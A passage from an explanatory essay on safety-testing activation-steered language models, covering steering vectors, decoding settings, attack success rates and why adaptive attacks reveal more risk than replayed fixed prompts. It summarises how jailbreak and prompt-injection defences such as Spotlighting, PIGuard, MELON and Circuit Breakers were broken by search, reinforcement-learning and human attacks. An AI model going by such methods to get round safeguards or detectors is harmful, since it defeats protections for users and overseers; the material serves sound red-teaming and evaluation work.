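# Testing the Safety of Steered Language Models: Adaptive Attacks, Steering Strength and Decoding

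## Steering, decoding and attack success rates

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and reply. It doesn't change the model's weights, the parameters learned in training. Researchers have used steering to shift honesty, sentiment, tone and sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear). According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the wanted behaviour, and takes little compute to apply.

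Steering an aligned model, meaning one trained to help users and refuse harmful requests, raises the question of whether it will still refuse those requests, such as when someone asks for help with a crime. A developer might compute and apply a steering vector to make the model answer in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read, instead of chatty prose, or to make it refuse fewer innocent questions.

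In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open-weight models. Their steering vectors worked as intended. A "compliance" vector cut Gemma-7B-it's refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and a JSON vector raised the same model's rate of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. They also sent each model 400 plainly worded harmful requests, with no attempt to trick it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 2% of them without steering and 38.5% with the compliance vector. An appendix table gives 4% and 36% instead, so the figures are approximate. The JSON vector has no obvious connection with safety, but it raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%.

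These numbers are alarming, but what they mean for another developer's model depends on what the steering vector did inside the network, which decoding method was used, and who judged the answers harmful.

### Refusal training and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

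P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Refusal training changes these probabilities. Developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or train it towards the answers that raters prefer. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes such fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the common approach. After this training, when a prompt asks for malware, the reply is likely to open with a token such as "Sorry". The refusal is a likely continuation of the text rather than the work of a separate filter, so anything that changes the probabilities can make it less likely. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, make the related point that refusal training suppresses a model's unsafe capabilities and does not erase them.

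Steering adds a vector to the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each token. This running vector is typically several thousand numbers long and starts as a representation of the token itself. Each layer takes it as input, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the initial representation and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. A steering vector added at a middle layer therefore affects all later layers and, through them, the probability that the next word is "Sorry".

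### The steering equation

Steering replaces a residual-stream vector h with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. With α = 0 the model runs as its makers left it. A larger α pushes harder in the direction of v, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. Some papers, including that of Li and colleagues, call α a multiplier and write it m.

Where does v come from? The usual recipe is a difference of means. The developer collects some texts that show the wanted behaviour and some that lack it, runs both sets through the model, records the residual-stream vectors at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

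v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their pairs from multiple-choice questions. The two texts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the final answer letter, which stands for the behaviour in one text and its opposite in the other. Whatever the two texts share cancels in the subtraction. The procedure needs no training, and the team reports that it takes less than five minutes on a single GPU. For format steering, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, paired a request with the same request plus an instruction such as "in JSON", and recorded the activations at the last token of each.

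An example with two numbers in place of several thousand shows the arithmetic. Say that two requests with the JSON instruction give the activations (3, 2) and (5, 4), and that the same two requests without it give (2, 3) and (2, 5). The means are (4, 3) and (2, 4), so

v = (4, 3) − (2, 4) = (2, −1)

A new request that doesn't mention JSON has activation h = (1, 2). The steered activation is (2, 1.5) at α = 0.5, (3, 1) at α = 1, and (−1, 3) at α = −1.

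The first number rose, as the developer intended, but the second fell. If the model uses the second number to recognise harmful requests, a vector built only for formatting has made them harder to recognise. Real models do have directions that matter for refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports switching refusal off by removing one such direction, although *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for different kinds of refusal.

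There are other ways to compute v. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compares the difference of means with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate the two sets of activations and whose weights then serve as the steering vector. Xiong and colleagues made their compliance vector without any harmful text. They paired 100 harmless instructions with a refusing opening and a complying one, then separated the two kinds of opening using principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which data vary most. After surveying the methods, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) chooses the difference of means as simpler and well supported. Most of the safety evidence concerns vectors of that type or similar ones.

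The strength needs as much care as the vector. Panickssery and colleagues found that large values of α degraded the text, in the judgement of human readers as well as of the model that they used as a grader, and they restricted the range for that reason. Stolfo and colleagues did not use a constant strength for format instructions at all. They first scale v to length 1, which gives a unit vector u, and then compute a fresh coefficient for each activation:

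c = z̄ − h·u

Here h·u measures how far the current activation already lies along the JSON direction, and z̄ is the average of h·u over inputs that contain the instruction. In the example, v has length √5, so u is roughly (0.89, −0.45) and z̄ is about 2.24. The activation (1, 2) has h·u = 0, so the rule adds the full 2.24 along u and moves it to (3, 1), the same point as α = 1 did before. The rule leaves an activation already at (3, 1) unchanged. Xiong and colleagues adopted this rule for their JSON vector, so their JSON results do not correspond to any single value of α.

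Papers also differ in where they add the steering vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it at one layer, at every token position after the user's prompt. Stolfo and colleagues also use one layer but steer all positions, including the prompt. Li and colleagues say in one place that they steer the prompt tokens and in another that they steer the positions after the prompt, so anyone repeating the test would have to find out which is correct. A safety test therefore evaluates a steered configuration, which consists of the model and its vector, strength, layers and token positions. If any of these changes, the earlier result applies to a different system.

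### Decoding policies

Steering changes the next-token probabilities, but something still has to turn probabilities into text. The rule that does so is the decoding policy.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature, written T. If a token has probability p at T = 1, its probability at another temperature is proportional to p raised to the power 1/T. Lowering T favours the most probable token, while raising it makes the probabilities more even. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most probable token approaches 1, which is why people call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

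Suppose a model has just read a harmful request and only three tokens could start its reply. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 the exponent 1/T is 2, so we square each probability to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, makes them probabilities again.

| Opening token | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| "Sure" | 0.30 | 0.20 |
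| "Here" | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With the same model, weights and prompt, greedy decoding always produces a reply that opens with "Sorry". Sampling produces a different opening in about two out of ten replies at temperature 0.5 and in four out of ten at temperature 1.

Two further settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k = 2 at T = 1, "Here" drops out, and the other two rescale to 0.67 and 0.33. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed p. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) trace this method to the observation that greedy decoding often produces dull, repetitive text. The effect of top-p depends on the temperature. With p = 0.7 and the temperature applied first, "Sorry" alone does not reach 0.7 at T = 1, so "Sure" stays in the draw.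 At T = 0.5, "Sorry" alone exceeds 0.7 and is the only token left, so sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding for that token. A test report that gives the temperature but not the top-k or top-p setting therefore omits information that can decide the result.

Greedy decoding sometimes returns different text for the same prompt, although in principle it should not. Computers round when they add, so the order in which a graphics processor sums its numbers can change the last digits of a probability, and that order can depend on which other users' requests the server is handling at the same time. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then diverges. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work by Atil and colleagues in which task accuracy varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs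 at temperature 0. A single greedy run is still a more repeatable measurement than a single sampled run.

### Harmful goals, judges and attack success rates

A harmful goal is what the attacker wants from the model, for example a working phishing email. The prompt is what the attacker types to get it. The simplest attack types the goal itself, and this is what Xiong and colleagues did in the experiment described above. More elaborate attacks, called jailbreaks, disguise or reframe the goal. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, state the attacker's task formally: find a prompt P such that

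JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

where LLM(P) is the model's response and G is the goal. The judge is the person, classifier or model that decides whether the response counts as harmful. The attack success rate, or ASR, is then

ASR = (goals for which the judge deems the attack successful) / (goals tested)

The attack success rate is called the one-shot rate when each goal gets one response. Attackers who are allowed to try again succeed more often, and the rate then depends on how the tester counts the attempts.

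The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on what the judge counts as success. Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if it did it badly, so malicious code with bugs still counts. This is sensible because they want to measure the model's willingness separately from its skill, but it means that an ASR of 38.5% does not imply that 38.5% of the answers would have helped a criminal. Li and colleagues have their judge, GPT-4o-mini, sort responses into safe, jailbroken and non-comprehensible, and they leave the last group out of the denominator. If 20 answers in 100 are harmful and another 20 are gibberish, their rule gives an ASR of 25%, whereas dividing by all 100 answers gives 20%. Gibberish was rare enough in their experiments for this to matter little. It could matter a good deal at steering strengths high enough to wreck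 the text, because including gibberish in the denominator makes a broken model look safe. Judges also make mistakes under either rule.

A model can reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything, so testers also report a false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. This rate depends heavily on which harmless requests they use. Xiong and colleagues found that unsteered Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 9% of harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Chao and colleagues found that the same model refused more than 60% of a set of harmless requests that are close in topic to harmful ones. The two teams used different refusal judges, which may explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it. A developer who steers a model to refuse less and tests it only on everyday prompts will learn little about the borderline requests where over-refusal is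 worst.

Two public collections supply most of the harmful goals in this literature. HarmBench, one of the two, contains 510 goals, of which 110 include images. Xiong and colleagues used the other 400, which are text only. Half of these are self-contained requests, a quarter refer to an accompanying passage, and a quarter ask the model to reproduce copyrighted material. The subjects range from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment, so a HarmBench score averages over harms of very different severity. Mazeika and colleagues built a separate judge for the copyright requests to check whether the protected text appears in the answer.

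JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful goals in ten categories and 100 benign requests, each matched in topic to one of the harmful goals. For example, a request for a business plan for a fake charity is paired with a request for a description of businesses that have misused donations. The pairing lets a tester measure the ASR and the false refusal rate on comparable requests. Chao and colleagues concede that some of the benign requests are borderline and that reasonable developers might refuse them. Each goal counts for one percentage point, so small differences between models on this benchmark deserve little weight.

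### The risk surface

The pieces now fit together. Steering strength changes the probabilities, the decoding policy turns the probabilities into text, and the ASR counts the results. So the ASR of a steered model is a function of both choices:

R(α, d) = ASR at steering strength α under decoding policy d

This function is the risk surface. It is specific to an adversary (a particular way of attacking) and a query budget (the number of calls to the model that the adversary may make for each goal), so a stronger adversary or a larger budget has its own surface. Each combination of steering strength and decoding policy is one cell, and the cells with α = 0 record the behavior of the unsteered model.

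The effects of steering and decoding can't be measured separately and added up, because the effect of α depends on the decoding policy. In the earlier example with three opening tokens, suppose that a compliance vector at α = 1 shifts their probabilities at T = 1 from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Greedy decoding still opens with "Sorry" every time, so a greedy test finds no change, but sampling now avoids "Sorry" in 50% of replies, up from 40%. Suppose that raising α to 1.5 changes the probabilities to 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10. Greedy decoding then opens with "Sure" every time, while sampling avoids "Sorry" in 58% of replies. The greedy test therefore understates the change at the lower strength and overstates it at the higher one. These numbers are invented, and an opening word does not settle whether the rest of the answer is harmful, but the example shows why no single correction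 factor would convert greedy results into sampled ones.

Published scores cover few combinations of steering strength (α) and temperature. HarmBench and JailbreakBench both prescribe greedy decoding, so an ordinary benchmark score for an unsteered model covers only α = 0 and temperature 0. Li and colleagues measured seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, but only with greedy decoding and one run for each setting, so their results don't cover other temperatures. The 38.5% that Xiong and colleagues report is for one strength, about 1.3. They tried values from 0 to 2 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and chose the one at which the quality of its answers to harmless questions matched that of the unsteered model. That is a reasonable way for a developer to choose α, but it gives no reason to think that the risk peaks at 1.3 or would be much lower at 1.0.

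The number of responses needed explains much of this. Five strengths and four decoding policies make twenty cells. With 400 goals per cell and one prompt per goal, that is 8,000 responses to generate and judge. If the adversary can send thirty queries per goal, the total can reach 240,000. Other settings, such as the maximum response length, also have to stay constant across cells. Mazeika and colleagues found that this setting alone could change the ASR by up to 30% under the keyword-matching judges of earlier work. They fixed it at 512 tokens, whereas JailbreakBench uses 150 by default, so scores from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable even for the same model.

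A developer only needs to measure attack success rates at the settings users can reach, but these often include more than the one combination that somebody tested. For example, a developer may raise the steering strength α after a complaint about formatting, and many services let customers set the temperature. Xiong and colleagues advise developers to repeat their safety tests whenever the steering vector, the layers or the strength changes. A change in the decoding policy is also a reason to repeat them.

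## Why a fixed set of attacks understates risk

Every risk surface depends on the adversary used to measure it, and the easiest adversary to test with is a fixed set of prompts. The tester collects attacks that worked on earlier models, or writes a few templates, sends them unchanged to the model under test and counts the harmful answers. An adaptive adversary watches how the system responds, learns what it can about the design, and revises the attack when it fails. Attack success rates from the two kinds of test can differ by more than ninety percentage points on the same system.

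### The lower-bound argument

A developer who claims that a model withstands attack is claiming that it withstands every attacker they mean to resist, including the best. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because the developer has to show that no attack works. The developer needs to limit the claim with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, for example "anyone with an ordinary account who sends up to 100 messages per goal and cannot access the weights". Carlini and colleagues also advise developers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since a design rarely stays secret.

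Within those limits, the risk depends on the strongest attacker, because attackers choose their inputs. Random testing is a poor substitute for such an attacker because it can miss rare failures that a deliberate search could find. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion cases.

A fixed attack set contains only some of the prompts that this attacker could send. For one harmful goal, let A be all the prompts available to the attacker and F the stored ones, and let s(p) be 1 if prompt p draws a harmful answer and 0 if it doesn't. F is part of A, and the maximum over part of a set cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set, so

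max s(p) over F ≤ max s(p) over A

Averaging over all the goals gives

ASR(fixed set) ≤ ASR(strongest attacker in scope)

If a fixed set of prompts succeeds on 4 of 100 goals, the strongest attacker succeeds on at least 4 and possibly all 100. The test therefore gives only a lower bound on the strongest attacker's success rate.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) made the same argument about image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true risk and the risk measured with that attack. A low measured risk can mean either that the model has few weaknesses or that the attack is bad at finding them.

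The inequality holds only if the judge is accurate, since a judge that marks harmless replies as harmful can push the measured rate above the true one. The stored prompts must also fit the attacker's budget, because a test with 500 prompts per goal gives no lower bound for an attacker who can send only 20. With sampled decoding, s(p) becomes a probability, so a small test can overestimate the true rate by chance.

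The lower bound applies to the strongest attacker in scope, and a particular adaptive attack may be weaker than a good fixed set of prompts. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks against each defence, reports a few cases in which its attacks did worse than the fixed ones because its rules required every new attack to differ from the examples it started from. *RATION* (2026), which proposes an access-control system for AI agents, reports that a single prompt handwritten to beat the system did worse than a benchmark's fixed attacks, probably because the benchmark's makers had already optimised those attacks against another agent. When a tester has both results, the higher success rate is the better lower bound. Counting a success on every goal where either attack works gives a better bound still, provided that the budget covers both.

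The hand-written prompt in *RATION* was "adaptive" in only one of the word's two senses. *PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes "defense-adaptive" attackers, who know how the defence works, from "iterative-adaptive" ones, who refine an attack by querying the target repeatedly. The prompt drew on knowledge of the design, but nobody revised it after seeing it fail, whereas a serious adversary would do both.

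### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers had already learned this from work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient, which measures how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error. By 2018 many papers had proposed defences that seemed to stop these attacks.

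*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine such defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the model's weaknesses in place. Some cleaned up the image before classifying it, using a step with no usable gradient, so the standard attack had no direction to follow. Because the cleaned image looks much like the original, an attacker can compute the gradient as though the step did nothing, and the result is accurate enough to find adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues used this and related techniques to defeat six of the seven completely and the other partially.

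Uesato and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using attacks that need no gradients. One defence had kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation, but these attacks reduced it to 0%. They had little success against adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacks generated during training, so a stronger attack does not defeat every defence.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They took thirteen defences from top conferences, almost all of which had already been tested against adaptive attacks, and circumvented every one. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own.

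Adaptive attacks can be partly automated, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded that they could not. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that assembles attacks from reusable parts. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the best standard tool, and it roughly matched that tool on the rest. Still, the word "adaptive" in a test report tells readers little unless they also know what the attacker knew, what they tried and when they gave up.

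### Twelve language model defences retested

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed that language model researchers had largely forgotten this lesson. Most developers tested their defences on stored prompts, or with generic attack software given little compute. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences.

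Two of the twelve address jailbreaks, and most of the others address prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something an AI system reads, such as a calendar entry, to make it act against its user. The injection results apply only by analogy to whether a steered model still refuses harmful requests, because that is a question about jailbreaks.

The attacks came from four families, all of which propose candidates, score them, select the best and update:

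- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to decide which tokens to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the scores that its attempts receive.
- Search attacks have a language model rewrite earlier attempts in the light of feedback, with at most 800 queries per scenario.
- Human attackers competed online for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part.

Most of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles email, messages and travel bookings and encounters text planted to redirect it. The table gives some of the search attack's results.

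| Defence | What it does | Underlying model | Fixed attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | MetaSecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | MetaSecAlign 70B | 4% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | Llama-3.3 70B | 2% (its developers' figure) | 96% |
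| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Gemini-2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Gemini-2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |

The paper's summary of the two prompting defences contrasts a success rate "as low as 1%" for fixed attacks with more than 95% under search. This is accurate, but it is the widest gap in the results. The 1% is for Spotlighting on a model whose developers had already trained it to resist injections. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, even the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 21% against Prompt Sandwiching. The search attack was less successful on GPT-5 Mini than on the other models, reaching 47% against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching.

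GPT-5 Mini also shows that a 0% score against a fixed attack may not be evidence that a defence works. The fixed attack scored 0% on this model with every defence and with none, yet the search attack scored 75% on the undefended model. Any defence added to GPT-5 Mini would therefore have passed the fixed test. *AutoDojo* reports the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, on which its fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time without any defence.

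PIGuard was the most resistant of the detectors, but with PIGuard in place, the Gemini agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

The results for MELON come closest to showing how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search attack reached a 76% success rate without being told about the defence. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of MELON's paper and implementation, the success rate rose to 95%.

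The two jailbreak defences are the most relevant to steering, and they fared no better. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 98% of the HarmBench goals tested against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and on 100% against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model's internal representations. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, after making only three changes to an attack used in the original evaluation. That attack directly alters the numerical representation of the input, which an ordinary user of a hosted model cannot access.

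The human attackers did best. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search was run only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

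### Limits of the evidence

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they expected to work best and generally followed the evaluation in the defence's own paper. This is the right way to find out whether a defence fails, but they acknowledge that the figures can't be used to rank defences. For example, the 71% for PIGuard and the 100% for Circuit Breakers come from different attacks on different tasks.

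Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates an underlying quantity, which depends on the goals, the attacker's resources and the definition of success. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the quantities they estimate are comparable.

Some of the increase in attack success from fixed to adaptive tests must come from trying more often, and some from learning between tries. The fixed figures that Nasr and colleagues measured on AgentDojo come from one template, while the search had up to 800 tries. To separate the two effects, a tester would need a fixed set with as many prompts as the search had queries. The adaptive results still count against the defences, because real attackers can also try more than once.

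The team also left out systems such as CaMeL, which decide an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would have failed by design in most of the chosen scenarios. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. The attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter would probably be worse at catching a steered model's failures to refuse, because recognising every possible harmful answer is much harder than checking a reply for a known secret.

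### Adaptive tests since 2025

Some developers of new defences now run adaptive tests. *AttriGuard* (2026) gave its attacker a description of the defence and 200 evaluations per case. Independent retests have generally found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks than Nasr and colleagues did. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest success rate against each defence on the small model Qwen3-4B averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average gap was 11.5 percentage points. Fixed attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. These results don't contradict Nasr and colleagues' 2025 study, which used different models and attacks, but they suggest that a jump of ninety points is not typical.

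Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note in a Google DeepMind report, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, that fixed injection attacks had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025. Attacks that people devised in a public red-teaming contest now succeed less than 1% of the time when replayed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. A tester who had only those prompts might conclude that prompt injection is no longer a problem.

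Kurakin and colleagues then attacked several models with a swarm of AI agents that shared notes and built on one another's best attempts. The swarm got models to follow planted instructions, including models that had looked robust on the public benchmarks. It succeeded more often when more capable models ran it. The researchers had switched off Gemini's external protections, and the planted instructions were for harmless, irrelevant actions, so the experiment tested whether a model follows an outsider's instructions, not whether it would carry out harmful ones.

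They also tried Siren, which they describe as the only reproducible open-source adaptive attacker. It rarely succeeded, even on older models. A developer who relied on Siren would have learned little about what the strongest attacker could do, even though the test was adaptive.

### The compute objection

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. A developer could fairly reply that real attackers have limited money and patience, and that a provider may ban an account that sends hundreds of suspicious messages.

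Where the search attack succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13, on Gemini-2.5 Pro with no defence, to 110, on GPT-5 Mini with MELON. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The medians understate the typical effort because they leave out the scenarios where the search failed, but a determined person could still send 110 messages by hand. Against the detectors, the search could see their confidence scores, which is an unrealistic advantage.

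The objection is stronger against the other automated methods. Reinforcement learning requires the hardware to retrain a language model. To optimise one short piece of text, the standard gradient attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries. The results against Circuit Breakers depend on reinforcement learning, so they are weaker evidence of what a casual attacker could do.

The effort an attack takes also matters in the human results. In one challenge on Gemini-2.5 Pro with reasoning enabled, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, or about one in 9 compared with one in 250. A test that records only whether anyone succeeded would count both versions as broken, although the version with MELON is much harder to attack.

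Evaluators should report the success rate at several query budgets. The strongest attacker's success rate cannot fall as the budget grows, because the attacker can ignore the extra queries. A developer who expects to ban abusive accounts after 50 messages can then check the rate at 50 queries, and at larger budgets in case the ban fails.

### What fixed sets are good for

Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". Because it is necessary, a fixed set of prompts is still worth keeping. The set's success rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, but that bound can be high enough to reveal a problem. If stored prompts already succeed on 35% of goals, the developer doesn't need an expensive search to find out that the model is vulnerable. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested jailbreak defences only on publicly circulating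 prompts, because a defence that fails against those can't be excused as having been built for cleverer attackers.

Many real attackers paste in prompts they found online, and a well-chosen set of public prompts is a realistic test of such attacks. Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors are useful in practice against these people, even though determined attackers get past the detectors.

Fixed sets also suit regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work. Because both versions receive the same prompts, any difference in the results comes from the system or from chance, not from a change in the attacks. The test is quick enough to run after every update, but it only detects whether old attacks have started working again, and a steered model may be vulnerable to different ones.

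### Stored prompts and steered models

The lower-bound argument also applies to steering vectors that aren't meant as defences, such as one that makes a model write JSON, because the claim that the steered model refuses harmful requests has the same form as a claim about a defence. Using a stored set of prompts is also a problem because attackers usually found them by trying them on unsteered models, and steering changes the activations that those prompts act on.

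An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that three prompts for the same harmful goal have these chances of drawing a harmful answer:

| Prompt | Unsteered (α = 0) | Steered (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% |
| C | 10% | 50% |

Suppose an attacker searches the unsteered model and finds prompt A, which succeeds 60% of the time and is added to the fixed set. A tester later replays A on the steered model, where it succeeds 20% of the time, and concludes that steering made the model safer. An attacker who then searches the steered model finds prompt B, which succeeds 70% of the time, so steering has increased the risk. The 20% is a valid lower bound on the steered model's risk, but the tester was wrong to compare it with the 60%, because A was selected for the unsteered model.

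Uesato and colleagues describe the same problem in image classifiers. Developers often tested a defended classifier by replaying adversarial examples found on the original, but Uesato and colleagues warn that the defended version can look robust simply because its weaknesses are different. They found one model that lost almost no accuracy under replayed attacks but had 0% accuracy under attacks made for it. *RATION* similarly cautions that its attacks were optimised against one system and replayed against others, so its results may underestimate how vulnerable the others are.

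The claim that this applies to steering is an inference from the image results and from how people build stored attack sets, not a measurement on steered models. Replayed attacks can reveal some of the danger. Li and colleagues used fixed jailbreak templates and saw success rates rise by more than 30% for some steering vectors. Xiong and colleagues avoided the limits of a fixed set by letting the attacker query the steered model directly.

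The size of the error probably depends on the steering strength α. At a very small α the model has barely changed, so the stored prompts should work about as well as before, but there is less reason to expect this at a larger α. A curve of replayed attack success against α would then mix the change in the model's safety with the loss of fit between the prompts and the model, and a drop at high strength could come from either. To tell them apart, the tester has to search for attacks again at each strength.

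## Building an adaptive adversary for a steered model

Searching for new attacks takes more preparation than replaying stored prompts, because the tester has to specify who controls the steering and what the attacker can see and know before choosing a method. An attack that needs the model's gradients can't measure the risk from someone typing into a chat window, and a test built around the chat window will understate the risk from someone who has downloaded the weights.

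### Who controls the steering

In the simplest case, a product's developer sets the vector, the strength and the layers, and the user only sends prompts. Xiong and colleagues assume this arrangement. Their attacker can't change the vector or see the activations, and learns about the model only from its replies. The tester then has only the deployed steered configuration to attack.

Other products might let the user set the strength, for example with a slider that makes replies more or less formal. The adversary should then choose the strength along with the prompt, and one query budget should cover all the positions. Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) at each position and reporting only the highest would understate the risk. For example, if an attacker succeeds on 30 of 100 goals at α = 0.5 and on 40 at α = 1, with 20 goals in both groups, a user who can move the slider succeeds on 30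 + 40 − 20 = 50. The adversary should also choose the temperature if users can change it. Testers should check which values the server accepts, because the programming interface might accept a strength of 5 even if the slider stops at 1.

Someone who downloads open weights and runs the model themselves can delete the developer's steering vector, add one that suppresses refusal, or fine-tune the model. Testing whether the model refuses with the original vector in place therefore provides very little evidence of how it will behave for this user.

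Open weights don't always give the attacker this much control. If a company runs a public model on its own servers with its own steering vector, attackers can download and study the same weights, but their attack still has to work on the company's copy. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tests a case like this, using a steering defence that makes AI agents less likely to obey instructions planted in the emails and web pages they read. The attacker may know the model's weights but has no access to the agent's tools, passwords or servers.

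### What the attacker sees and knows

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, the attacker sees only the text of the reply. At the next, the attacker also sees scores such as token probabilities. With full access, the attacker can read the activations and compute gradients.

Token probabilities let an attacker see partial progress. If a rewording cuts the probability of an opening "Sorry" from 0.9 to 0.6, greedy decoding still produces the same refusal, so only an attacker who sees the probabilities can tell that the rewording helped.

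Some models also show their reasoning before the answer. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) scored the reasoning and final answers of fifteen such models for harmful content. For every model, the reasoning was more harmful on average than the answer. In some cases the model worked through harmful details in its reasoning and then refused in its answer. If a product displays the reasoning, the attacker can use it as feedback, and the judge should read both the reasoning and the answer.

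Knowledge of the design is a separate matter from access. Russinovich tests three degrees of it:

- An attacker who can only query the defended model rewords the planted instruction again and again, guided by the outputs.
- An attacker who has read the paper reruns its published procedure on the public weights, builds a substitute vector, and optimises attacks against that copy.
- An attacker who has the exact vector and strength computes gradients through the defended model itself.

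The third attacker tests whether any of the protection comes from keeping the vector secret. The same three tests would also suit a vector that isn't a defence, such as a JSON vector. The method for making one is public, so an outsider who knows which model a company uses could build a close copy of the company's vector. The developer already has the real vector and can run the exact-vector test without guessing what an outsider might reconstruct.

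### The attack loop and its four versions

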